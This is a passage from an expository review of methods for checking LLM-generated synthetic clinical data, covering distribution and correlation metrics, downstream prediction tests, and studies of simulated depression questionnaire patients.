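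Missing entries need a separate check, but most of these studies avoided the problem. Momosaki and colleagues found no body mass index (BMI) for 27% of otherwise eligible hospital stays, and they lost 49% of the total when they removed incomplete records. The three models then produced tables with no missing entries. A programmer who tests software on such a table will not learn how it handles a missing BMI.

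### One variable at a time

A table can pass all of these checks and still be badly wrong. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, asked GPT-4o to generate records for 6,166 surgical patients, the same number they had selected from VitalDB, a public dataset from Seoul National University Hospital. Their first prompt described 13 columns in words and gave no figures. GPT-4o returned a complete table with only valid codes and a correctly calculated BMI in every row.

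In that table, 50% of the patients had a blood transfusion during surgery, compared with 5% in reality. Half had diabetes (10% in reality), the average operation took 6.5 hours instead of 2.3, and the average patient weighed 97 kg instead of 62. Anaesthetists grade patients' health before surgery from 1 to 6, and grade 5 means the patient is not expected to survive without the operation. In GPT-4o's table, 19% of patients were grade 5, compared with none in the real data.

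The averages suggest this happened because a program drew every value in a range with equal probability. GPT-4o's patients were aged 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.5, and were 150 to 199 cm tall with a mean of 174.5. Both means lie exactly halfway between the extremes. The even split between yes and no for transfusion, diabetes and hypertension fits the same explanation. Barr and colleagues nevertheless describe these means and ranges as plausible for surgical patients. A description-only prompt can produce better data than this. Tornqvist and colleagues got far better Parkinson's data from GPT-4, although they also gave it an example patient built from published averages.

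For a yes-or-no variable, comparing two percentages is enough. For a measurement, the usual starting point is the standardized mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the variable's spread. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation in the real data, and m′ and s′ those in the synthetic data, then

SMD = |m − m′| / √((s² + s′²) / 2)

In the hip-fracture study, real patients had a mean Barthel Index of 15.9 on admission, with a standard deviation of 26.6. The synthetic patients generated by GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 11.7. Dividing the 11-point difference by the pooled standard deviation of 20.5 gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.54, which is large. Researchers often treat an SMD under 0.1 as small.

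The SMD depends on the shape of the distribution only through its mean and standard deviation, so two very different sets of patients can have an SMD of zero. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the share of real patients with a value of x or less, and F′(x) the same share among synthetic patients. Then

W = ∫ |F(x) − F′(x)| dx

With equal numbers of real and synthetic patients, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their values after both lists are sorted and paired from lowest to highest. Suppose four real patients have Barthel scores of 0, 5, 10 and 45, and four synthetic ones have 0, 0, 0 and 60. Both groups average 15, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is zero. The gaps are 0, 5, 10 and 15, so the Wasserstein distance is 7.5 points. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation of the real values makes it comparable between variables.

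Gemini 3.8 Flash's table was close to this example. Its mean Barthel Index on admission was 15.9 and its standard deviation 26.6, exactly as in the real data. But its median was 0 and its upper quartile 26, compared with 5 and 15 in the real data. The standardized Wasserstein distance was 0.234, or about six points on the scale. The table had too many completely dependent patients and too many fairly independent ones, and these errors offset each other in the mean.

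Gemini's averages were also too close to the targets to be explained by chance. The mean of 1,000 patients drawn at random from the correct distribution would typically miss the target by about 0.025 standard deviations. Claude's mean SMD over nine variables was 0.027, about what random sampling would give. Gemini's was 0.001, and its counts of men, women, fracture types and operations matched the real counts exactly. Some process must have adjusted the values to fit. Momosaki and colleagues point out that the chat interface did not show whether hidden computation took place. Agreement this close is therefore a sign that the values were fitted to the prompt, and is little evidence of the model's knowledge of hip fractures.

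### When the targets are in the prompt

In their second prompt, Barr and colleagues gave GPT-4o the mean, standard deviation and range of each measurement in VitalDB and the percentage in each category. They then tested each of the 13 columns for a difference from the real data, found no statistically significant difference in 12, and concluded that GPT-4o can replicate key statistical properties of real surgical data.

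The 12 matching columns are weak evidence. For 11 of them, the prompt contained the answer, so the test measured whether GPT-4o could follow an instruction. The twelfth was the case ID, a row number that runs from 1 to 6,166 in both tables and so always matches. BMI was the only column that GPT-4o had to derive from others, and it was the only one that did not match.

The statistical test is also the wrong one for showing similarity. A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two groups are the same. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and differences are harder to detect with fewer patients. With 20 patients in each group, nearly any synthetic dataset would "match". To show similarity, the researchers would have to state in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, say one year of age, and show that the confidence interval for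 the difference stays within that limit. With 6,166 patients, the averages would probably have passed. The published intervals imply that the difference in mean age was between −0.2 and 0.8 years. But the tests compared only averages and proportions, not the spread of any variable. Some of the printed p-values also don't fit the printed confidence intervals. For BMI, the paper gives a p-value of 0.023, but the intervals imply one well below 0.001.

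BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so it depends on how height and weight vary together. The published figures are enough to work out what went wrong, although the paper does not make this calculation. A 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 1.96 standard errors either side, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The interval for the real patients' mean height is 162.30 to 162.73 cm, which gives a standard deviation of (0.215 / 1.96) × √6,166, or about 8.6 cm. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 11.6 kg for their weights.

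If a program draws height and weight independently, the mean BMI is the mean weight times the mean of 1/height². Because heights vary, the mean of 1/height² is about 0.382, slightly larger than 1/1.625², so the mean BMI is 61.75 × 0.382 = 23.6. The standard deviation of weight is 18.8% of its mean. For height it is 5.3%, which counts double because height is squared. Combining the two gives √(0.188² + 0.106²) = 0.216, so the standard deviation of BMI is 21.6% of 23.6, or 5.1.

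| | Real patients | GPT-4o's patients | Expected if height and weight are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean BMI | 23.32 | 23.60 | 23.6 |
| Standard deviation of BMI | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Share with BMI above 30 | 3% | 11% | 10% |

GPT-4o's figures are almost exactly what drawing height and weight independently would produce. In real people, taller patients tend to weigh more, which narrows the range of BMI. The real figures imply a correlation of about 0.57 between height and weight, while GPT-4o's imply one near zero. Its table must therefore include short patients with the weight of tall ones, and vice versa.

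The last row of the table assumes that BMI follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true. On that assumption, about 200 of the 6,166 real patients would be obese, compared with about 680 of GPT-4o's. The share with a BMI under 18.5, the usual limit for underweight, would be about 9% among the real patients and 16% among GPT-4o's. Barr and colleagues' test flagged BMI for a difference of 0.28 in the mean, which has no clinical importance, but they did not test the standard deviation, which was 44% too large.

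The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess relationships between variables in their first surgical dataset from GPT-4o. Momosaki and colleagues report that the same group later compared neurosurgical data from GPT-4o with data from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of deep-learning generator. In that comparison, the group found that relationships between pairs of variables and the results of clinical analyses broadly held up, though some effects changed in size. GPT-4o can therefore preserve some relationships between variables, but it can't be assumed to have done so in a dataset where they were not assessed, such as the first one.

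### Relationships between variables

For measurements, the standard check is to calculate the correlation between every pair of variables in the real data and again in the synthetic data, and to average the differences. If ρᵢⱼ is the real correlation between variables i and j, and ρ′ᵢⱼ the synthetic one, then for p variables

correlation difference = (1/K) Σ |ρᵢⱼ − ρ′ᵢⱼ|, with K = p(p − 1)/2

where the sum runs over all K pairs. Momosaki and colleagues had nine measurements and so 36 pairs, and they used Spearman correlations, which compare patients' rankings and are less sensitive to extreme values. Other researchers square the differences or average them in another way under a similar name, so figures from two papers are rarely comparable.

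Categories need a different measure. Escudié and colleagues compare the real and synthetic values in each cell of a two-way table, such as the share of patients who are women with breast cancer, and average the differences. In the invented example of sex and haemoglobin from the first section, all four cells are wrong by 0.06, although both marginal distributions are perfect. The average becomes misleading when there are many cells. On the cancer data, PGM's average error was only 0.002, even though the rule check found contradictory codes in most of its rows. The error was so low because nearly all of the roughly 60,000 possible code pairs are empty in the real data and close to empty in the synthetic data.

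The prompt in the hip-fracture study contained no correlations. It told the models only to keep the relationships within each patient clinically plausible.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SMD, nine variables | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Mean standardized Wasserstein distance | 0.253 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
| Mean correlation difference, 36 pairs | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
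| Largest correlation difference | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Claude's largest error was in the correlation between length of stay and total units of rehabilitation. Patients who stay longer receive more rehabilitation, and the correlation in the real data was 0.729. It was 0.016 in Claude's table, 0.407 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.837 in Gemini's. All three models tied the start of rehabilitation too closely to the date of surgery, with correlations of 0.422 to 0.775, compared with 0.295 in the real data. Textbooks describe rehabilitation as following surgery, but the two dates were only loosely related in these hospitals.

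A mean difference of about 0.1 is hard to judge without knowing how a table of unrelated columns would have scored. Momosaki and colleagues did not include that baseline because drawing random values would have required arbitrary assumptions about each variable's distribution. A baseline for correlations doesn't require drawing values, since the expected correlation between unrelated columns is zero. The paper prints the correlations for ten clinically important pairs of variables. If every synthetic correlation were zero, the mean difference over those pairs would be 0.273. Claude's was 0.272, so its table was on average about as far from the real correlations as a table with no relationships at all. It got some pairs partly right but made others much too strong. The mean difference was 0.134 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.114 for Gemini, roughly half the baseline.

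GPT-5.6 Sol got the direction of the relationship wrong in 12 of the 36 pairs, and the others each got it wrong in 15. Many of these correlations are close to zero in reality, so a wrong sign means little for them.

Lin and Yu (2025), in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, found that commercial models produced reliable records for small sets of variables but lost realistic distributions and correlations as the number of variables grew. The hip fracture results cover only twelve variables, which is few for a hospital record, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

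Correlations cover only two variables at a time and only relationships that run steadily up or down. If both very thin and very heavy patients recover poorly, the correlation between BMI and recovery may be zero even though BMI matters a great deal. One way to check the whole table is to mix real and synthetic rows and train a classifier to tell them apart. Miletic and Sariyar (2025) score this with the propensity mean-squared error in *Utility-based Analysis of Statistical Approaches and Deep Learning Models for Synthetic Data*. If eᵢ is the classifier's estimated probability that row i is synthetic, and there are N rows in equal numbers of each kind, the score is (1/N) Σ (eᵢ − 0.5)². It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 0.25 when it is always certain and right. However, a classifier can succeed for trivial reasons, such as synthetic weights that all have one decimal place.

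Comparisons that pool all patients can also hide errors confined to one sex or ethnic group, so bias needs separate tests. Generated questionnaire answers need a check that they vary enough from patient to patient.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

Even a good measure of resemblance does not establish whether an analysis would give the same result on synthetic data as on real data. The most direct way to find out is to run one on both. Before generating any synthetic data, researchers set aside some real patients, whose records they do not use in the prompt, the summary statistics or the generator's training. They then fit the same kind of predictive model to the synthetic data and to the remaining real data, and measure how well each model predicts outcomes for the patients they set aside. The difference between the two scores is how much predictive performance is lost by using synthetic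 data for that task.

Momosaki and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to predict patients' Barthel Index at discharge from the other 11 variables. They scored the predictions with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every patient the average, and negative for anything worse. The model trained on real patients scored 0.262. The models trained on synthetic patients scored 0.167 with GPT-5.6 Sol's data, 0.146 with Gemini's and −0.080 with Claude's.

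The model trained on real data had a typical error of 28.8 points on the Barthel scale. The typical error was 30.6 for the model trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's synthetic table, 31.0 for Gemini's and 34.9 for Claude's. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 33.6, so even training on real data improved predictions only modestly, and training on the best synthetic table lost about a third of that improvement.

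The averages predicted these scores poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol's means were by far the furthest from the real ones, yet it produced the most useful data, probably because regression depends on how variables move together. Choosing between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude by SMD would have favored Claude, whose data were less useful for this purpose.

Claude's data also show why the test must use real patients. When the researchers trained and tested on different parts of Claude's own table, R-squared was 0.634, far higher than was possible with real data, because Claude had made recovery much too predictable. After adjusting for the other variables, each additional standard deviation of rehabilitation in Claude's table was associated with function at discharge that was 0.487 standard deviations better, compared with 0.007 in real patients. A researcher who relied on this table would report that more rehabilitation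 goes with much better recovery, which the real records do not support.

Each model generated only one table, on 13 September 2026, so a poor score could reflect a weak model or an unlucky run. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the rows of that one table, so they don't capture variation between requests. The researchers added the regression after planning the study. They tested on the same 1,000 patients whose averages had gone into the prompt, which gave the synthetic data a small advantage, and compared the results with cross-validation on real data, which is a slightly different test. They call the work exploratory and decline to rank the models. The broad finding doesn't depend on a ranking, because each table combined excellent averages with large errors in the relationships between variables.

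A single prediction task is also a narrow test, because synthetic data can pass it with the wrong correlations, as Miletic and Sariyar show. They simulated patients with ten features, only four of which affected the outcome. A small fine-tuned language model made nearly all the correlations too weak but kept their relative sizes, so a classifier trained on its data still relied mostly on the right features. CTGAN, a GAN, reproduced the correlations more closely overall, but in its data one of the four important features became useless for prediction and two irrelevant ones appeared to matter, and a classifier trained on that data did worse. They conclude that wrong correlations harm prediction mainly when their relative sizes change. This conclusion does not apply to a study that estimates how strongly a treatment is associated with recovery, because the study's result is the size of that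 relationship, which will be wrong if the synthetic data halve every correlation.

Evaluators should test synthetic data on the task it will be used for, and they should record the acceptable loss in performance before seeing the scores. How small that loss must be depends on the intended use.

### Comparison with conventional generators

Statisticians were generating synthetic tables long before language models existed, and their methods take little computing power. Two are common in health research. The synthpop package builds a table one column at a time, drawing the first column from the real distribution and then predicting each later column from the ones before it, usually with decision trees. Each prediction includes random variation, so the output is not a copy. A copula method models each column's distribution and, separately, how strongly the columns vary together.

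Miletic and Sariyar compared synthpop and a copula with several deep-learning generators and a fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, on simulated data and on three real datasets about breast cancer, diabetes and physical fitness. They repeated each generation ten times. Synthpop was the best method overall. The copula did almost as well on simulated data but failed on the fitness data, where classifiers trained on its output learned almost nothing. Miletic and Sariyar attribute this failure to whole-number columns such as the count of sit-ups. The language model gave acceptable results at best, and took hours on two high-end graphics processors, while the statistical methods took seconds or minutes. Synthpop becomes slow with more than about 30 columns, so the comparison may be different for datasets of that size.

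DistilGPT-2 is a tiny model by current standards. In Escudié and colleagues' comparison of seven generators on the cancer data, the language model, GReaT, had the largest pairwise error, but it was the only one they did not tune. Tuning cut the error of TabDDPM, a diffusion model, from 0.0475 to 0.0006 and moved it from among the worst to second place. Neither study is much evidence of what a large model can do from a prompt.

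The Parkinson's study by Tornqvist and colleagues, in which a copula matched individual columns better than GPT-4 did, is still the closest to a direct comparison. Since then, researchers have mostly compared prompted models with GANs, as in the neurosurgical study. Miletic and Sariyar found that GANs were often the weaker methods, so performing only as well as a GAN is a modest result.

A prompted model can work without patient records, which synthpop and an ordinary copula need. But a hospital willing to release means and standard deviations may also be willing to release correlations. For nine variables that adds 36 numbers, and a correlation calculated over a thousand patients reveals very little about any one patient. With those numbers, a short copula program can reproduce the relationships closely by design, without relying on a language model to approximate them from the medical literature.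 In the surgical data, adding just the correlation between height and weight (0.57) would have removed most of the error in BMI. A language model is still useful when the correlations are unavailable, and for writing the copula program.

### Prompts that contain rules

Another approach is to put much more information about the real data into the prompt. Alomari (2026) did this in *Adaptive refinement and prompt-guided conditioning for clinically realistic LLM-generated synthetic pediatric data*, using records from a children's intensive care unit in China. The task was to predict which children would stay longer than three days. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,220 records with ten variables, including age, blood test results, admitting department and length of stay.

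The prompt gave separate ranges, averages and frequencies for short and long stays. It also listed the strongest correlations and the pairs of variables that were together most informative about the outcome, such as age and department. It included three example patients for each group. A CTGAN generated these examples so that no real child's record went to the companies behind the models. Alomari used Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and a version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned on 1,000 CTGAN patients. The target for each run was 4,000 synthetic children.

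A series of filters removed 41% to 49% of the synthetic records. The strictest filter compared the distribution of each measurement in the synthetic and real data, then discarded records from ranges where synthetic values were too common. The final filter used a classifier trained on data from real children to predict each synthetic child's length of stay, and removed the record if the stated length of stay disagreed with the prediction.

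Classifiers trained on the remaining data did about as well on real children as those trained on data from CTGAN or TVAE, another deep-learning generator. None matched a classifier trained on real data. The fine-tuned model had the lowest correlation difference of all the methods, at 0.065. The results are respectable, but with only two or three runs per model they are too uncertain to tell the methods apart. For Claude, which had two runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction.

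It is also unclear how much the language models contributed to these results. The examples came from a generator trained on real records, and real records were also used to decide which rows to keep. Filtering considerably reduced the average Wasserstein distance, but this was almost guaranteed because reducing that distance was the filter's stated target. The discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real from synthetic rows, was slightly better at recognizing the synthetic data after the final filter than before it.

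Alomari reports that synthetic data combined with only 20% of the real records gave better predictions than all the real records on nearly every measure. However, a classifier trained on real children's records had already screened the synthetic ones, so the mixture contained information from more than 20% of the real records. The method could be valuable to a hospital with few patients, but the experiment does not show how well it would work if the hospital had to write its prompt and train its filters on only a fifth of the data.

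Both the prompt and the filters require full access to patient records, and anyone with that access could run synthpop instead, which Alomari did not include. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) argues that language models suit text, which has an order, whereas the columns of a table have none. In its method, *TabSSD*, the model therefore writes a program instead of patient records. The model receives a description of the data as chained decision trees, similar to those in synthpop, and the program it writes generates the table on the hospital's own computer. A statistician can read the program before running it and check, for instance, whether the weights it generates depend on height.

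## Checking whether simulated patients differ as real patients do

A clinician who reads synthetic patients one at a time cannot tell how common such patients are or how much they differ from one another. Suppose a model generates 100 depressed patients who all sleep badly, feel tired and have lost interest in things. Clinics see such patients every day, so the clinician could approve all 100 without noticing that none of them sleeps well but feels worthless. Two studies from 2026 measured this problem using depression questionnaires, which tens of thousands of real people have answered in large surveys.

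On the main one, the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks as 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth symptom (thoughts of death or self-harm), so its totals run from 0 to 24. On both, a total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 or more as severe. Scoring guidance for the PHQ-9 moves from watchful waiting to active treatment at a total of 10.

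### Plausible cases in the wrong proportions

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in the PHQ-8 as Americans of various backgrounds. Combining five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses gave 120 cohorts, each with one fixed description. Each model answered 30 times per cohort from a clinician's intake note and 30 times from a first-person version of the same facts, for a total of 28,800 responses. The prompt asked for answers that were statistically likely for that group in the US population.

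Keough compared the scores with NHANES, a national health survey that asks a representative sample of Americans the same questions. The main comparison pools survey data from 2005 to 2018. It uses only the 14,400 responses for cisgender personas, because NHANES does not record gender identity.

| PHQ-8 total | Simulated | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 or below | 27% | 77% |
| 5 to 9 | 55% | 15% |
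| 10 or above | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| 20 or above | 0% | 0.6% |

Every group that Keough could check scored too high, by amounts ranging from 2.8 points for high-income personas to 5.5 for low-income ones. The low-income description also mentioned Medicaid, the public insurance programme, whose members have worse health than other people on low incomes. Compared with real adults who have both a low income and Medicaid, the low-income personas scored 4.2 points too high rather than 5.5. Wording the description as a clinician's note rather than a self-description made a difference of only 0.3 points.

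The typical American adult has hardly any symptoms. The most common total in the survey is 0 and the median is 2, compared with 8 and 7 in the simulated data. This gap is hard to explain by saying that the models described a typical member of each group and ignored the extremes.

The simulated patients look much better when checked one at a time. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression, so a patient with a total of 10 or more should score at least 2 on one of those symptoms. Of the 9,590 responses with such totals, 257 (2.68%) broke this rule. When Keough kept each total but redrew the individual answers at random from the same model's usual answers, 10.4% broke it. GLM-4.7 did no better than chance, at 6.2%, while DeepSeek-V3 almost never broke the rule.

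The study shows that these cases pass one arithmetic rule. It is reasonable to infer that a clinician would approve them too, but no clinician read them.

### How much of the excess is real

NHANES interviewers asked the questions aloud until 2020, and people report more symptoms when they answer privately. In the 2021–2023 survey, participants answered on a computer, and the national mean was 3.97, up from 2.98 in the years Keough mainly used. Compared with the newer figures, the excess is about one point smaller in every group, but the smallest excess is still 1.8 points. Depression also became more common after 2020, so the change in method explains only part of the rise.

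The prompt also described the person as a patient completing a set of clinical questionnaires, and people who visit a doctor score higher than the general public. Keough estimates from published clinic data that primary-care patients have a mean score of 4.6 to 5.6, which would leave 1.4 to 2.4 points of the average excess of 4.0 unexplained. The models overstate depression by either standard, but the error for simulated clinic patients would be roughly half that in the headline figures.

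The study covers cheap models available around the start of 2026, so it doesn't show how stronger ones would do. The fixed descriptions are a more basic limit, because 30 answers to one description are repeated answers for one persona, and nothing in the prompt asked for 30 different people. At the national rate, about 85 of the 14,400 cisgender responses would have been severe. None were, but the design itself makes extreme scores less likely. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the spread of the models' scores matches that of real people, and withdrew such a claim from an earlier version of the paper.

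### Racial disparities and other group differences

In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults score 0.24 points higher. When Keough compared simulated patients who differed only in race, Black personas scored 0.13 points lower than White ones and Hispanic personas 0.03 points lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Asian adults score lower than White adults in the survey, and the models reproduced that. A researcher who used the simulated data to study racial disparities would find little or no gap for Black and Hispanic patients, and someone who relied on the data for a fairness audit could wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

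However, the simulated pairs have the same income level, while the survey averages are not adjusted for income. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average, and low-income adults in the survey score 2.02 points higher than high-income adults. If the share of people with low incomes were 16 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and the share with high incomes 16 percentage points lower, income alone would produce a gap of 0.16 × 2.02 = 0.32 points. The models' small racial differences at a given income could therefore be partly accurate. Comparing real adults of the same income would settle this.

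The models disagree with one another, regardless of the survey. Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 placed Black personas 0.39 and 0.56 points below White ones, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini placed them about 0.22 points above. They can't all be right, and the pooled average hides this disagreement.

All four models also gave transgender personas higher scores, by an average of 2.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. Keough found no national data to check this against.

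Subtracting a fixed number from each group's scores would correct the averages but leave other errors. Which symptoms tended to occur together differed between simulated groups, most between income levels and between transgender and cisgender personas. Some of these differences may be realistic, because Keough compared the simulated groups only with each other, not with the same groups in the survey. Separate corrections for race, gender, income and relationship status would also be about 0.4 points too high or too low for combinations of these traits.

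### Two answers to the same prompt

When Keough gave a model the same description twice, the two totals fell in different severity categories about a third of the time (35% with the clinician's note and 32% with the self-description). With the clinician's note, 56% of these changes crossed the treatment threshold of 10, so about one pair in five implied different decisions about whether the patient should start treatment.

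Keough counts this as a failure, but some disagreement between responses is necessary if each one represents a different person. A description such as "single, Hispanic, middle-income woman" fits millions of people, and they do not all have the same score. In the survey, 77.1% of adults had totals of 0 to 4, 15.4% had 5 to 9, and 7.5% had 10 or more. The chance that two random adults fall in different categories is therefore 1 − (0.771² + 0.154² + 0.075²), or about 38%, and the models' rate is no higher than that.

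Variation between responses becomes a fault when they are all supposed to describe the same patient. If a training program generated a patient's score again the next day, the patient might move from mild to moderate depression. The simplest solution is to save the first set of answers in the patient's record. Taking the most common category over several responses is less dependable. DeepSeek-V3 needed five responses for that category to match its usual one 90% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash needed seven. For the other two models, 15 were not enough.

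Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. In a separate test on 12 cohorts, it cut category changes from 37% to 2% for GPT-4o-mini but had no clear effect on GLM-4.7. At that setting, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash returned the same total all 30 times for most cohorts. This repetition hides borderline cases, and a dataset made that way would contain copies of one patient.

### Patients with the same total

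Two patients can have the same PHQ-9 total and very different illnesses. In this invented example, all four patients score 12:

| Symptom | Real A | Real B | Simulated A | Simulated B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low mood | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appetite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
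| Poor concentration | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row-by-row differences add up to 8 points between the real patients and 2 between the simulated ones. The average of this sum over many pairs measures how varied a group is. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports this average for 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing only people with equal totals prevents the excess severity Keough found from distorting the result.

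The researchers used a one-line prompt to tell each model it was a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression, then compared its PHQ-9 answers with those of 41,714 adults in NHANES. They repeated the test with questionnaires on anxiety, physical symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, trauma and eating disorders, using other groups of real respondents. Wherever there was enough data to judge, real people with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated ones.

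On the PHQ-9, GPT-5.2's simulated patients varied the least, 11.2 times less than real respondents. Those from GPT-4o and the very small GPT-4.1-nano varied the most, but still 3.5 times less than real respondents, so a larger or newer model does not necessarily produce more varied patients. The gap was nearly as wide (3.2 to 8.2 times) when the comparison group was older Chinese adults at the start of a depression trial, so comparing simulated patients with the general public does not fully explain it.

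On the PHQ-9, simulated patients were more likely than real respondents to report at least some of every symptom. Among those with totals of 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, and simulated patients to at most 4.5%. At least 99% of the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47–62% of real respondents with the same totals. However, simulated patients were less likely to report symptoms that are unusual for the named condition. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, 21% of them reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real respondents with the same totals.

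### Why "moderate" becomes 18

*The Average Patient* is named after the hypothesis that a model given only a condition and a severity may answer each question at the level typical of that severity. For moderate depression that level is 2, "more than half the days". Nine answers of 2 add up to 18, which is moderately severe and well above the moderate band of 10 to 14. Real patients usually reach 12 or 13 with a mixture of high and low answers, as in the invented example.

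The same reasoning predicts a total of 9 for mild depression and 27 for severe. The models' median totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate and 25 for severe, so the hypothesis fits the moderate total well, the severe total fairly well and the mild total badly. The models may have taken "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually implies a total of at least 10. But when the researchers replaced the label with a description of a mild effect on daily life, the two models tested this way still gave totals above the mild band at least 94% of the time.

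The paper also gives a general limit on variety, which it calls an information budget. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a question with four equally likely answers has two. If P is the persona in the prompt, X the whole set of answers and Xₖ the answer to question k, then

H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | P)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the whole set of answers, I(P; X) is the information that passes from the persona into the answers, and the sum is the total of the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their personas differ in ways that affect the answers, or because individual answers vary by chance.

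Both sources of variation were small in this experiment. Naming one of four severities adds at most two bits. Each answer had 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness on average, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 among real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, 0.29 bits per answer adds up to 2.6 bits, equivalent to about six equally likely sets of answers for a persona. At 0.73 bits per answer, the equivalent is about 97 sets. The same calculation for real respondents gives between 1,300 and 12,500.

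Adding random noise to the answers would increase the entropy but not produce realistic patients. Among real people with the same total score, sleep problems tend to go with tiredness. The researchers measured how closely such relationships between symptoms in the simulated data matched those in the survey, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.13 to 0.61, and real samples of the same size scored 0.53 to 0.77. Adding enough noise to make the simulated patients as varied as real ones reduced agreement to 0.12 or less.

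### Comparison with people who feign illness

Psychologists study faking by asking healthy people to answer as if they were ill. *The Average Patient* uses data from such an experiment with university students, who rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Of them, 69 had been injured. Another 39 had not been injured but were told that an injury would reduce their tuition fees and that nobody would find out.

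The students who faked symptoms answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, and the uncertainty range (75% to 103%) includes no difference. The 17 models, playing an injured student who answers honestly, gave that answer at most 37% as often. A simple classifier could tell 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but could not detect the fakers. The test on the fakers is weak because there were so few students, and the results come from a single experiment. Still, they suggest that people who invent an illness leave out some of its symptoms, which the models rarely do.

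### Which remedies helped

The researchers tried several changes to the PHQ-9 prompt on seven models. The figures below are medians, and 100% means as much variety as among real people with the same total scores.

| Prompt | Variety | Totals in the requested band |
|---|---|---|
| Severity in one line | 16% | 39% |
| With a short biography | 23% | 47% |
| With a reminder that people differ | 29% | 48% |
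| Target total instead of a severity | 35% | 68% |
| With five real sets of answers | 48% | 83% |

Real examples helped most, which fits the information budget because they contain information about symptoms. A name, job and recent misfortune also add information, but little of it affected the answers. Detailed personas from two published patient simulators, TalkDep and CACTUS, reached about 40%, and none of the 52 combinations of model and prompt exceeded 57%. Letting models reason before answering often brought more of their totals into the right band (the share rose from 52% to 98% for GPT-5-mini) but did not reliably increase variety.

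*Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) builds personas from the anonymized posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depression or anxiety. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then filled in the PHQ-9 repeatedly for each persona. A posting history contains far more about a person than a severity label, but different personas may still give the same answers. When models filled in the PHQ-9 as the 400 different CACTUS clients, only 43–68% of the clients had a distinct set of answers, compared with 97–98% of real people.

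A better solution is to choose the symptoms before the model writes. For simulated interviews, the researchers gave five models a real person's nine PHQ-9 answers as private background and asked them to speak as that patient. A second model then scored the transcripts. These interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variety in the real answers. Answers drawn from a statistical model fitted to the survey worked nearly as well, so a team does not need to put anyone's real answers in a prompt. Poulett and colleagues handled the penicillin allergies the same way.

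How simulated patients are built affects the results when they are used to test other software. Patients built from real answers lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, so a program that reported every symptom as present would be right only 81% of the time. Patients given only a severity label lacked almost none, so the same program would look nearly perfect on them. These patients could also make a genuine assessment program look worse than it is. Such a program put 42–61% of the patients with real answers in the correct severity band but only 20–26% of those with a severity label, mostly because the patients with a label described more symptoms than it implied.

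Predictions learned from simulated patients can be badly wrong too. In another test, the researchers trained a model on simulated patients to predict from the first eight PHQ-9 answers whether someone had thoughts of death or self-harm. Among real people whose eight answers totalled 15 to 19, 38.5% had such thoughts, but the model predicted 73%. Adjusting its predictions with data from 1,000 real people removed most of the error.

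Real data can also correct a summary figure directly. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using a limited number of real survey responses. Using most of them to correct the simulated estimate worked far better than using all of them to fine-tune the model. This correction suits a researcher who wants the average score or the share of scores above 10, but it does not make the simulated patients more varied.

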